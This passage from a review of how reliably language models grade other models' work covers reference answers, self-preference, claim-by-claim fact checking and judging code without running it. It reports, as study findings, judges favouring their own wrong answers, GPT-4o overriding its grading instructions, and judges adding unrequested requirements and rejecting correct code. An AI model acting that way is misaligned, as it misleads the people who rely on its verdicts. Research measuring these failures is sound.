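| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: own answer | Solved: expert's answer | Failed: no reference | Failed: own answer | Failed: expert's answer |
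|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the right response comes first in half of the pairs, chance agreement is 50% and these kappas convert to accuracy as (1 + κ) / 2. Without a reference, GPT-4o therefore picked the right response in about 89% of pairs on questions it had solved and 65% on questions it had failed. Accuracy on the failed questions fell to 58% when the reference was GPT-4o's own wrong answer and rose to about 92% when it was the expert's answer.

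One finance question shows how this can happen. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out what its accounts should show for the year to 31 December 2023. Under the accounting standard IFRS 16, a company can spread the cost of cheap leased items evenly over the lease. The total of $21,000 comes to $875 a month, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 of this, so the accounts show the other $4,875 as owed.

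Suppose a judge overlooks the rule and counts only the cash paid, $3,000. If one response gives $7,875 and the other gives $3,000, the judge will probably pick the second because it matches the judge's own calculation. Giving the judge its own solution as a reference makes this mistake more likely, since the prompt says that "the reference answer is always correct". With the expert's solution, the judge only has to look for $7,875.

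Using GPT-4o's own answers as references when it acted as a judge raised its F1 score from 0.82 to 0.86 over all pairs, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.54 on the questions that GPT-4o had failed. Such references are easy to obtain, but the average score alone doesn't show that they made GPT-4o a worse judge on those questions.

An expert's answer can also make up for a weaker judge. When responses were graded one at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.63 with expert references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with references it wrote itself. In pairwise grading they scored about the same, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86. But an expert reference is not enough by itself. METEOR, an older program that scores word overlap, reached a kappa of only 0.28 when it was used to pick the response closer to the expert's answer.

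### Wrong, unrelated and machine-written references

Krumdick and colleagues also tried using as references GPT-4o answers that humans had marked as correct. Most of the advantage of expert-written references seems to come from their being correct. They conclude that it is enough for a person to check a model's answers, which should usually take less time than writing references.

They then gave the judges references that contained mistakes. The judges rejected many more right responses and accepted few wrong ones, as one would expect if they trusted the reference. An unrelated reference did not have this effect. A slightly wrong reference can therefore do more damage than an irrelevant one or none, so the 15 bad references in MT-Bench were a problem for anyone who used them.

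The judges did not always follow a wrong reference, mostly by accident, as when a judge wrongly marked a response as matching the reference. But GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference deliberately. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities (insurance products that pay a regular income) and IRAs (American retirement savings accounts). GPT-4o flagged the mistake and marked the response correct, against its instructions.

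*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen judges would follow a false reference answer to a short factual question when told to grade by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed true references 98.5% of the time, but only 49.8% when the false answer came from another question. More plausible false answers cut its score by 22 points instead of 49. The loss nearly disappeared when the false reference was something the judge itself believed. GPT-5, a newer model, lost less than 3 points on each of the four question sets.

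The researchers count GPT-4o's departures from the reference as failures, because the task was to follow it. For someone who wants to know whether an answer is true, these departures are partly a safeguard, because a judge is right to reject a false answer even if the answer key marks it correct. GPT-5 follows the key more closely, which makes it a more predictable grader but also makes mistakes in the key more likely to end up in the scores.

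### A puzzle in single grading

The judges also graded the 1,036 responses one at a time. GPT-4o did worse here even on questions it had solved, where its kappa was 0.46 without a reference. On questions it had failed, its kappa was 0.16.

When the judges had an expert's reference, the order reversed. GPT-4o scored 0.59 on questions it had solved and 0.81 on questions it had failed, and Yi scored 0.43 and 0.65. Krumdick and colleagues do not explain why being able to answer a question would make a judge worse at grading it, and the reason is not obvious.

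Some of it may be chance. With a second set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.57 and 0.67, a difference well within the margin of error, and Yi did better on the questions it had solved.

The F1 scores from the first set of prompts suggest a further explanation. They were almost the same for the two groups of questions, 0.86 and 0.84. F1 for the label "right" ignores the wrong responses that a judge correctly rejects, while kappa takes them into account, so the two groups probably differ in their wrong responses. If GPT-4o made as many false acceptances as false rejections, then

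share of right responses = 1 − (1 − F1) / (1 − κ)

By this estimate, about 66% of the responses were right on questions that GPT-4o had solved, and 16% on those it had failed. It would then have accepted about 27% of the wrong responses in the first group and 3% in the second, and rejected about 15% of the right responses in each. These are rough estimates because the scores have wide margins of error.

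Strict grading could produce such a difference. A wrong response to an easier question may well have the right final figure but a mistake in the working, which a judge can miss if it compares only the final figure with the reference. On a harder question, the final figure is more likely to be wrong, and a judge can easily detect that it doesn't match the reference.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

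On average, the judges had a higher false positive rate on their own responses than on those of other models, with every type of reference. The gap was widest when a judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and narrower when it had an expert's answer.

This gap, which researchers call self-preference, could arise without any favouritism. A judge's own wrong responses are all to questions it failed, whereas other models' wrong responses include some to questions it solved. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong responses on questions it failed and 10% on questions it solved, no matter which model wrote them. If half of the other models' wrong responses are to questions the judge failed and half are to questions it solved, its false positive rate is 60% on its own responses and 35% on theirs.

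Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, removed this problem by comparing responses to the same question. They took questions on which a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and measured how strongly it preferred that answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's bad answer and measured again. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared across four earlier experiments they reproduced.

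The 89.6% reduction is relative to a measure that counts any vote for the judge's own bad answer as self-preference, including votes cast by mistake. *No Free Labels* already accounts for some of these mistakes by comparing a judge's own responses with those of other models, so cutting its gap by 89.6% as well would be wrong.

Some self-preference remained. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% probability of being the better answer, 23 points higher than it gave other models' wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, it showed no preference for its own wrong answers.

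*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. It found harmful self-preference mainly on questions the judge had answered incorrectly, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their stricter comparison and found that it helped some models, but Qwen models tended to favour themselves more.

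### Does a judge have to be able to solve the problem?

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge should be trusted only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference answer. This is a sensible precaution, but solving a problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging it. GPT-4o picked the right response in about 65% of pairs on questions it had failed, clearly better than guessing. Even on questions it had solved, its grades for single responses agreed only moderately with the human labels.

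Models can probably judge some answers to problems they can't solve, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Factoring a large number is hard, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the accounting rule behind a finance answer may still spot an arithmetic mistake in it.

The gap between solved and failed questions may have other causes. Questions that a judge fails tend to be harder, and their wrong answers may be more convincing to any reader. Some pairs also include the judge's own response, which is right on solved questions and wrong on failed ones, so even a slight preference for its own reasoning would widen the gap.

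Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, repeated the split with eleven judges and single grading. On exam questions from MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it had solved and 33% on those it had failed. Much of this gap came from the mix of responses. When a judge can solve a question, the candidates usually can too, so most of the responses it grades are correct. These judges also leaned towards the verdict "correct", which makes a judge look more accurate when most responses are right. On MMLU-Pro, the share of responses they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share.

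Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between solving and judging, controlling for whether the response was right. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. They conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, but this overstates the result. If a judge solves and judges correctly at similar rates, a correlation of 0.25 means that its judging accuracy is about 25 percentage points higher on questions it can solve than on those it can't, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on its verdicts.

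In the pairwise test in *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o's kappa dropped from 0.78 on questions it could solve to 0.30 on questions it couldn't. The mix of right and wrong responses can't explain this drop either, because every pair contained one of each.

Lin and colleagues also tested using a judge's own answer as the reference. On MMLU-Pro, this improved judging once the judge could solve more than about half of the questions, though they expect the threshold to differ elsewhere. This fits the finance results, where the judge's own answer helped on questions it had solved and mostly hurt on those it had failed.

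In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models judge, without reference answers, each other's solutions to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Better solvers were generally better judges. The link was clearest on problems of medium difficulty, while on easy problems a judge's solving ability made little difference.

The difficulty of a problem mainly affected how often judges recognized right answers. How often they caught wrong ones depended more on the model that wrote the answer, because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A judge tested on weak models' answers may have a much higher false positive rate on strong models' answers, even on the same questions. When the researchers used judges to filter strong models' answers, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than Qwen 2.5 7B, and neither helped much.

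The judges in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can solve more problems and score far higher on JudgeBench, so they should less often have to judge questions they can't answer themselves. BFF-Bench may be too easy to show whether they also judge better on the questions they still fail. GPT-4o failed about 60 of the 200 questions, but a model that failed 5% would leave only ten to test it on. Repeating the study with the strongest current models would therefore require harder questions, and each would probably take an expert more than an hour to write.

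## Factual claims checked one by one

The finance judges gave each response a single label. That works poorly for a biography or a history lesson, which may contain dozens of statements, most of them right and a few wrong. For these texts, researchers have a model split the response into individual claims and check each one against documents found by a search. The judge can then label claims without having learned the facts in training, but its labels depend on how the text was split and what the search returned. "Supported" labels have been much more reliable than "unsupported" ones, so the resulting scores tend to be too low.

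### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) developed the method on biographies. The researchers asked three chatbots to write about 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Freelancers revised the lists, and other freelancers then checked every fact against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the share of facts marked as supported, and ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

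This labelling cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. For each fact, a program fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a model uses them to decide whether the fact is true or false.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extends the method beyond biographies by using Google Search. Wei, Yang and colleagues presented it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), along with LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. A claim like "His notable film credits include The Game" is clear next to the actor's Wikipedia page but useless as a search query, because it doesn't name the actor. SAFE therefore has a model rewrite each claim to make sense by itself. The model then drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, searches for evidence on the rest and labels them.

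*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found weaknesses in both methods. Both extract every claim, including opinions such as "I am 1000% better", which no search can confirm. In a small test, SAFE's relevance check also removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked, and uses the surrounding sentences to fill in names and dates. A model then compares each claim with up to ten search results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure of factuality.

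### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, and her younger daughter, Irène, won one in 1935. Her notebooks are a time capsule." The paragraph contains one error, because Irène was the elder daughter.

| Claim after splitting and rewriting | Right label | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported | The model adds trivial claims, such as "Warsaw is a place" |
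| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported | The search results don't mention the year |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes | Supported | The claim still says "she", so the search finds nothing useful |
| Irène was Marie Curie's younger daughter | Unsupported | The model drops the word "younger", and the error disappears |
| Irène won a Nobel Prize in 1935 | Supported | A strict judge objects that she shared it with her husband |
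| Marie Curie's notebooks are a time capsule | None, since nobody can check it | The claim stays in and counts as unsupported |

The correct score is 4 out of 5, or 80%. If the claim about the notebooks is included, the score falls to 67%. If that claim is left out but the word "younger" is dropped, the score rises to 100%. The judge could produce any of these scores while correctly labeling every claim it receives.

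Some sentences can't be split without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a karate title that "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the title and the reputation, but confirming both doesn't show that the title strengthened the reputation.

The search causes many of the remaining errors. When Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their ChatGPT-based checker, 70% occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. The checker had the right passage and still got the label wrong in only 3% of them.

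### Accurate scores from inaccurate labels

Min and colleagues report that their automatic score has an error of less than 2%. That figure is for a chatbot's overall score, where wrong labels can cancel out, and achieving it requires choosing the right checker for each chatbot.

One checker, which combined a small Llama model with a second method based on word probabilities, scored InstructGPT at 41.1% and ChatGPT at 58.7%, very close to the human scores of 42.5% and 58.3%. A checker based on ChatGPT gave less accurate scores, 47.6% and 65.1%, but was better at labelling single facts. Its F1 scores for finding unsupported facts were 87.5% for InstructGPT and 80.2% for ChatGPT, compared with 83.2% and 70.5% for the Llama checker. The ChatGPT checker's mistakes were mostly unsupported facts that it accepted, which raised the scores. The Llama checker made more mistakes, but they went in both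 directions and largely cancelled out.

That balance didn't hold for the third chatbot, PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. The Llama checker gave it 61.6%, almost ten points below the human score. No checker came within two points of the human score for all three chatbots.

### SAFE against human labellers

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with the freelancers' on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore data. The labels matched 72% of the time. The researchers then judged a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, with full internet access. They found SAFE right in 76 cases and the freelancers right in 19. SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than the human labelling.

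If SAFE and the freelancers were correct whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the freelancers about 77%. Both figures are upper limits, because nobody re-examined the labels they agreed on.

The comparison also favoured SAFE because the freelancers had to judge facts by Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the whole web. A freelancer who followed the instructions and rejected a true fact missing from Wikipedia would therefore be marked wrong. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported facts about little-known people and found support for three elsewhere on the web. The labelling rules may have mattered too. If a biography wrongly says that a singer appeared in a certain TV show, the follow-up fact that the show is a TV show counts as irrelevant under FActScore's rules, even though a search would confirm it.

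The freelancers' agreement with each other suggests that carelessness was not the main cause. If each had made mistakes independently on 23% of the facts, two of them would have agreed on only about 65%. They actually agreed on 88% to 96%, depending on the chatbot. A second freelancer working under the same rules would therefore probably have repeated most of the labels that the researchers would count as mistakes.

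Wei and colleagues describe these labels as crowdsourced, although the freelancers had listed fact-checking as a skill and passed a two-hour test. Other crowd workers are much less reliable. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to decide whether texts were consistent with a source. The researchers rejected almost half of the submissions, often for copied or meaningless explanations. Even among the rest, agreement between workers was barely above chance (kappa 0.07). A judge could be much more accurate than such workers and still be far worse than an expert. Comparing SAFE with experts would require experts to label a random sample of all the facts, including those on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed.

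### What an "unsupported" label is worth

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore's labels. The researchers sampled 300 claims from the answers of six versions of a small Llama model, half of which VeriScore had labelled supported and half unsupported. Two of them labelled the claims separately, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They had to rely on the search results rather than their own knowledge, and they labelled a claim unsupported if they could not tell whether the evidence supported it.

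The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50. VeriScore's labels matched one annotator's on 80% of the claims and the other's on 75%, about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other. On the 203 claims where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels.

This lowers the factuality score. If the two percentages hold for all claims, then

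share of claims supported by the evidence = 0.97 × score + 0.35 × (1 − score)

The original Llama model scored 35% on biographies, which would correspond to a true share of about 57%. It scored 62% on a set of general factual requests, which would correspond to about 73%. The correction narrows the gap between the two scores by more than a third. On the biographies, VeriScore would be rejecting about 40% of the claims that its search results support.

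These estimates are rough because they rely on claims that two people labelled the same way, which are probably easier than average. The percentages may also differ between candidates. When a candidate makes few false claims, a larger share of its rejected claims is likely to be true, so a single correction won't suit every candidate.

True claims for which the search finds no evidence lower the score further, and the audit doesn't count them as mistakes. Such claims may be common. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most claims with that label are ones for which the search was inconclusive.

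The choice of source therefore has a large effect on scores. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the original Llama model's score dropped from 35% to 14%. They were comparing five training methods meant to make models more factual. Most differences between the methods were only a few points, and changing the source also changed their ranking.

VeriScore can also inflate scores, because it gives credit for true claims that don't answer the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do in general. Nearly all of its claims were supported. For the models that gave long answers, removing claims judged irrelevant lowered scores by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests. But the model that judged relevance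 was too strict, since the annotators confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

### When the judge has the whole source

If missing evidence is part of the problem, "unsupported" labels should be more reliable when the judge gets the complete document that is supposed to support the claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) tested judges this way on 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing YouTube videos. Three newer models judged whether the cited video's transcript, title, description and upload date supported each claim.

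Two annotators checked separate samples, each split about evenly between claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and claims it had rejected. The second annotator found 46 of 101 claims unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. Gemini 3 Flash also rejected five claims that this annotator accepted, so the annotator confirmed 46 of its 51 "unsupported" labels, or 90%. VeriScore's figure was 65%, though the two tests also used different judge models and different kinds of claims.

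A check of about 50 accepted claims found no mistakes, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 95% of the claims in the full dataset, so it could have missed at least as many unsupported claims as it caught.

The first annotator agreed less with the judges. GPT-5.2 disagreed with this annotator on 18 of 102 claims, including 12 that it rejected and the annotator accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute these rejections to GPT-5.2's stricter standard for exaggeration. Across the whole dataset, GPT-5.2 rejected 12% to 19% of the claims, depending on the subject, while the other two judges rejected 4% to 7%. GPT-5.2 labelled most of the claims it rejected "overstated".

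Such cases can be hard to settle. According to one video, the nail changes caused by a genetic disorder become less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that they become less severe. Grok accepted the claim, but the other two judges rejected it. Gemini's wording is wrong, but a reader might think it makes no practical difference. It is therefore worth checking how strict each judge is before comparing error rates from different judges.

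Even here the evidence was sometimes incomplete, because a transcript leaves out whatever appears only on screen. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for about 1,000 of the claims, half of which had been labelled unsupported. About 125 of the unsupported claims, or a quarter, changed to supported.

### Correcting old labels

Nahum and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the human labels of four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark for judging whether a text is consistent with a source. They took 160 items from each dataset and had GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, label them using four prompts. When the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

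| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Researchers found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Correcting these labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83% and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the items for review, rose from 74% to 83%. Llama 3 8B rose only from 52% to 55%. DeBERTa, a small model trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%. Its training labels had not been corrected, so it may have learned some of their errors.

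Re-checking only the labels that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disagreed with favours those models, because any labelling mistakes they repeated stayed in the gold labels. Based on the table, the models disagreed with about 182 of the 640 labels, and the researchers sided with the models on about 84 of these, which raised the models' combined accuracy from about 72% to 85%. If 5% of the other 458 labels were also wrong, the true figure would be about 81%. The improvement would disappear only if 18% of those 458 were wrong, which is more than the 13% that the researchers found among all 640 items. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

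Agreement among several models doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, looked for outdated labels in fact-checking datasets by finding claims where three models agreed with each other but not with the label. They concluded that the dataset's evidence was outdated or incomplete in every such case, including 57 of the 500 claims in the AVeriTeC dataset, and left these claims out of part of their evaluation. One example is the claim that the US Surgeon General had previously said that masks don't protect the general public from catching the coronavirus. The dataset labelled it true, but all three models labelled it false after reading a later article about changes in official advice. The Surgeon General did say this on Twitter in February 2020, so the original label was right. Removing the claim from the test would hide a mistake that all three models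 made.

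## Code judged without running it

Code can usually be judged on better evidence than the search results used to check factual claims, because anyone can run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Researchers therefore take most of their gold labels for code from tests. The judges in this section only read the code, which takes less work than setting up an environment to run it and also works when nobody has written tests. Models are often used this way. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of models as judges of software, and 27 of them dealt with generated code. By late 2026 the best judges made few mistakes on short programs, but many others still rejected a large share of correct ones.

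### Tests as gold labels

A test suite is a list of inputs, each with the output that a correct program should give. Researchers label a program correct if it passes every test and wrong if it fails any. Suppose the task is "Return the second-largest distinct number in a list", and there are two attempts in Python:

```python
def program_a(numbers):
    distinct = sorted(set(numbers))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None

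def program_b(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[-2] if len(ordered) > 1 else None
```

Program A removes duplicates, sorts the remaining numbers and returns the second-to-last. Program B does the same but keeps the duplicates, so for the list 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3. If the only test is the list 4, 1, 9, both programs return 4 and are labeled "correct". If another test expects −1 for a list with a single number, program A fails it even though the task doesn't mention that case.

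A judge that reads the code can make the same two mistakes. If it works through only 4, 1, 9, it accepts program B, which is a false positive. If it rejects program A because a Python set has no order, overlooking that the program sorts the set afterwards, that is a false negative. Rejecting program A because it doesn't report an error for a single number would also be a false negative.

Weak tests are common in published benchmarks. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked the 230 Java problems in the CoderEval benchmark. An empty function passed the tests for 9 of them, and a function that only returned a fixed value such as 0 passed for another 17. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that the released tests for a set of Python problems from the MBPP benchmark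 never called the function they were meant to check, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Once Farrag made the tests run, none of the buggy programs passed.

Tests can also be too strict and reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to real software, are broken. Some tests required details that the task description left out, and others passed incomplete solutions. Engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so the audit would have missed any faults in the other tasks.

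Code can also pass its tests and still fall short of what the software's maintainers would accept. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five models released in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have accepted about 37% of those 265. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged years before. After adjusting for the acceptance rate of human patches, METR concludes that roughly half of the models' test-passing patches would not be merged.

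Maintainers rejected some of the patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style, so fewer than half may have been wrong. In 1 of the 27 issues they checked, they also found a valid patch that the tests had rejected.

### Picking the correct program from a pair

JudgeBench has only 42 pairs of programs. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built 5,352 pairs from programming contest problems, covering three tasks:

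- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** Models write several programs for each problem. The researchers pair a program that passes all the tests with one that fails at least one.
- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** Models get a program that failed, along with its error message, and try to fix it. The researchers pair a successful repair with an unsuccessful one.
- **Test writing (840 pairs).** Models get a problem and a test input, and predict the output. The researchers compare the prediction with the known output, then pair a correct test with an incorrect one that uses a different input.

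As in JudgeBench, problems were dropped if a model's attempts were all right or all wrong. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its score is its average accuracy across the two orders. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Reasons at length | Code generation | Code repair | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79% | 83% | 77% |
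| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Self-Taught 70B, trained as a judge | No | 57% | 60% | 52% |

Models that reason at length before answering were much better at judging code. Qwen3-8B beat a model trained as a judge and almost nine times its size by 14 points on code generation, but by only 2 on test writing. Training a reasoning model as a judge didn't help either. RM-R1-32B, which was trained this way, scored 66% on code generation, 9 points less than Qwen3-32B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data used to train judges contain too little code and mostly reflect general human preferences.

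Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour whichever program came second.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only about 70% of the pairs it had written itself. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style and formatting influence the verdicts. Their choice of problems could also explain the gap, because a problem stays in the benchmark only if the model writing the code sometimes fails it, and the problems that a stronger model sometimes fails are harder.

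Judges did worse when they scored each program separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B gave the correct program a higher score in 39% of pairs and a lower one in 11%, and the rest were ties. Breaking the ties at random would make it about 64% accurate, compared with 75% when it saw both programs together. Scoring programs separately is closer to real use, because someone reviewing new code rarely gets to choose between two versions knowing that one is correct.

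### One program at a time

Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge the correctness of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the models themselves. They gave each model a description of the task and one program at a time. GPT-4 Turbo performed best, but it still did not judge the programs well.

| GPT-4 Turbo | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
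|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 50% | 28% | 61% | 0.21 |
| Python | 35% | 54% | 55.5% | 0.10 |

The researchers examined a sample of mistakes from all eight judges. In 37% of the false positives, the judge had missed a bug. In another 32% it lacked information about the surrounding code, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false negatives (33%) was the judge criticizing statements that were not in the program or reporting something missing that was there.

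GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods, all of which had passed their tests. Crupi and colleagues interpret this as a bias against human code. Their measure subtracts the share of programs that pass the tests from the share that the judge accepts. Since they had kept only human solutions that passed, the difference could not be positive for human code.

Comparing correct human code with correct model code is fairer. The published figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo accepted about 80% of the model-written Java methods that passed, compared with 53% of the human-written ones. The gap is still large, but problem difficulty may explain some of it, because every problem has a human solution, whereas the models presumably solved mostly the easier ones.

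Another experiment used 332 correct programs that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo had accepted. The researchers planted a small bug in one copy of each program and made a harmless change to another copy, such as renaming a variable. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 97% of the Python programs with a planted bug, but also 36% of those with a harmless change. The 97% figure may therefore overstate how well it understood the code.

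### When judges reject correct code

Newer judges miss far fewer bugs, but many of them still reject correct programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on three Python benchmarks. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the false negative rate (the share of correct programs rejected) rose from 41.9% when the judge gave only a verdict to 60.7% when it also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix.

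Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag first checked the programs against stronger tests, removed those with doubtful labels and added Java versions of one benchmark. The final set had 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. The table shows the false negative rates.

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
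|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, labels corrected again | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The second correction was necessary because many of the rejections were justified. Farrag investigated every supposedly correct program that a judge had rejected and, with the help of other checks, found real defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit. Because the search concentrated on rejected programs, defects may remain in accepted ones, and the last row may be slightly too low. That row also leaves out programs that fail only at numeric limits, such as when a number is too large for its Java type. Counting those programs as correct gives 5.0% and 8.7%.

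The false positive rate was 1.0% when judges gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Asking for the explanation and fix therefore caught hardly any more bugs, but it made the rejections more useful. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, showed that for 35 and 21 the program would keep calling itself with the same values, and swapped two arguments to correct this. When judges rejected buggy programs, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests, or 85.1% on the two strongest test suites. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug.

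Fixes to correct programs are riskier. Of 121 such fixes, 35 failed the tests or did not run. Farrag estimates that asking for explanations and fixes for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would produce about two more false rejections and nine working repairs. This is worthwhile for a programmer who will check the repairs, but an automated system that uses only the verdict would get the extra false rejections without benefiting from the repairs.

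In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found an even larger imbalance in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Each of the benchmark's 114 pairs has a correct and a buggy module for the same specification, and judges saw one module at a time. Six of the twelve judges appear below.

| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
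| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Every judge except Llama accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but between 2% and 59% of the correct modules were rejected, depending on the judge. Some judges misapplied Verilog's rules or treated legal constructs as errors. Others added requirements that were not in the specification, like the judge that required program A to report an error.

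A judge that rejects most code will also reject most buggy code, whether or not it has found the bug. Llama rejected 74% of the buggy modules but identified the real fault in only 41%. The strongest judges nearly always gave the right reason.

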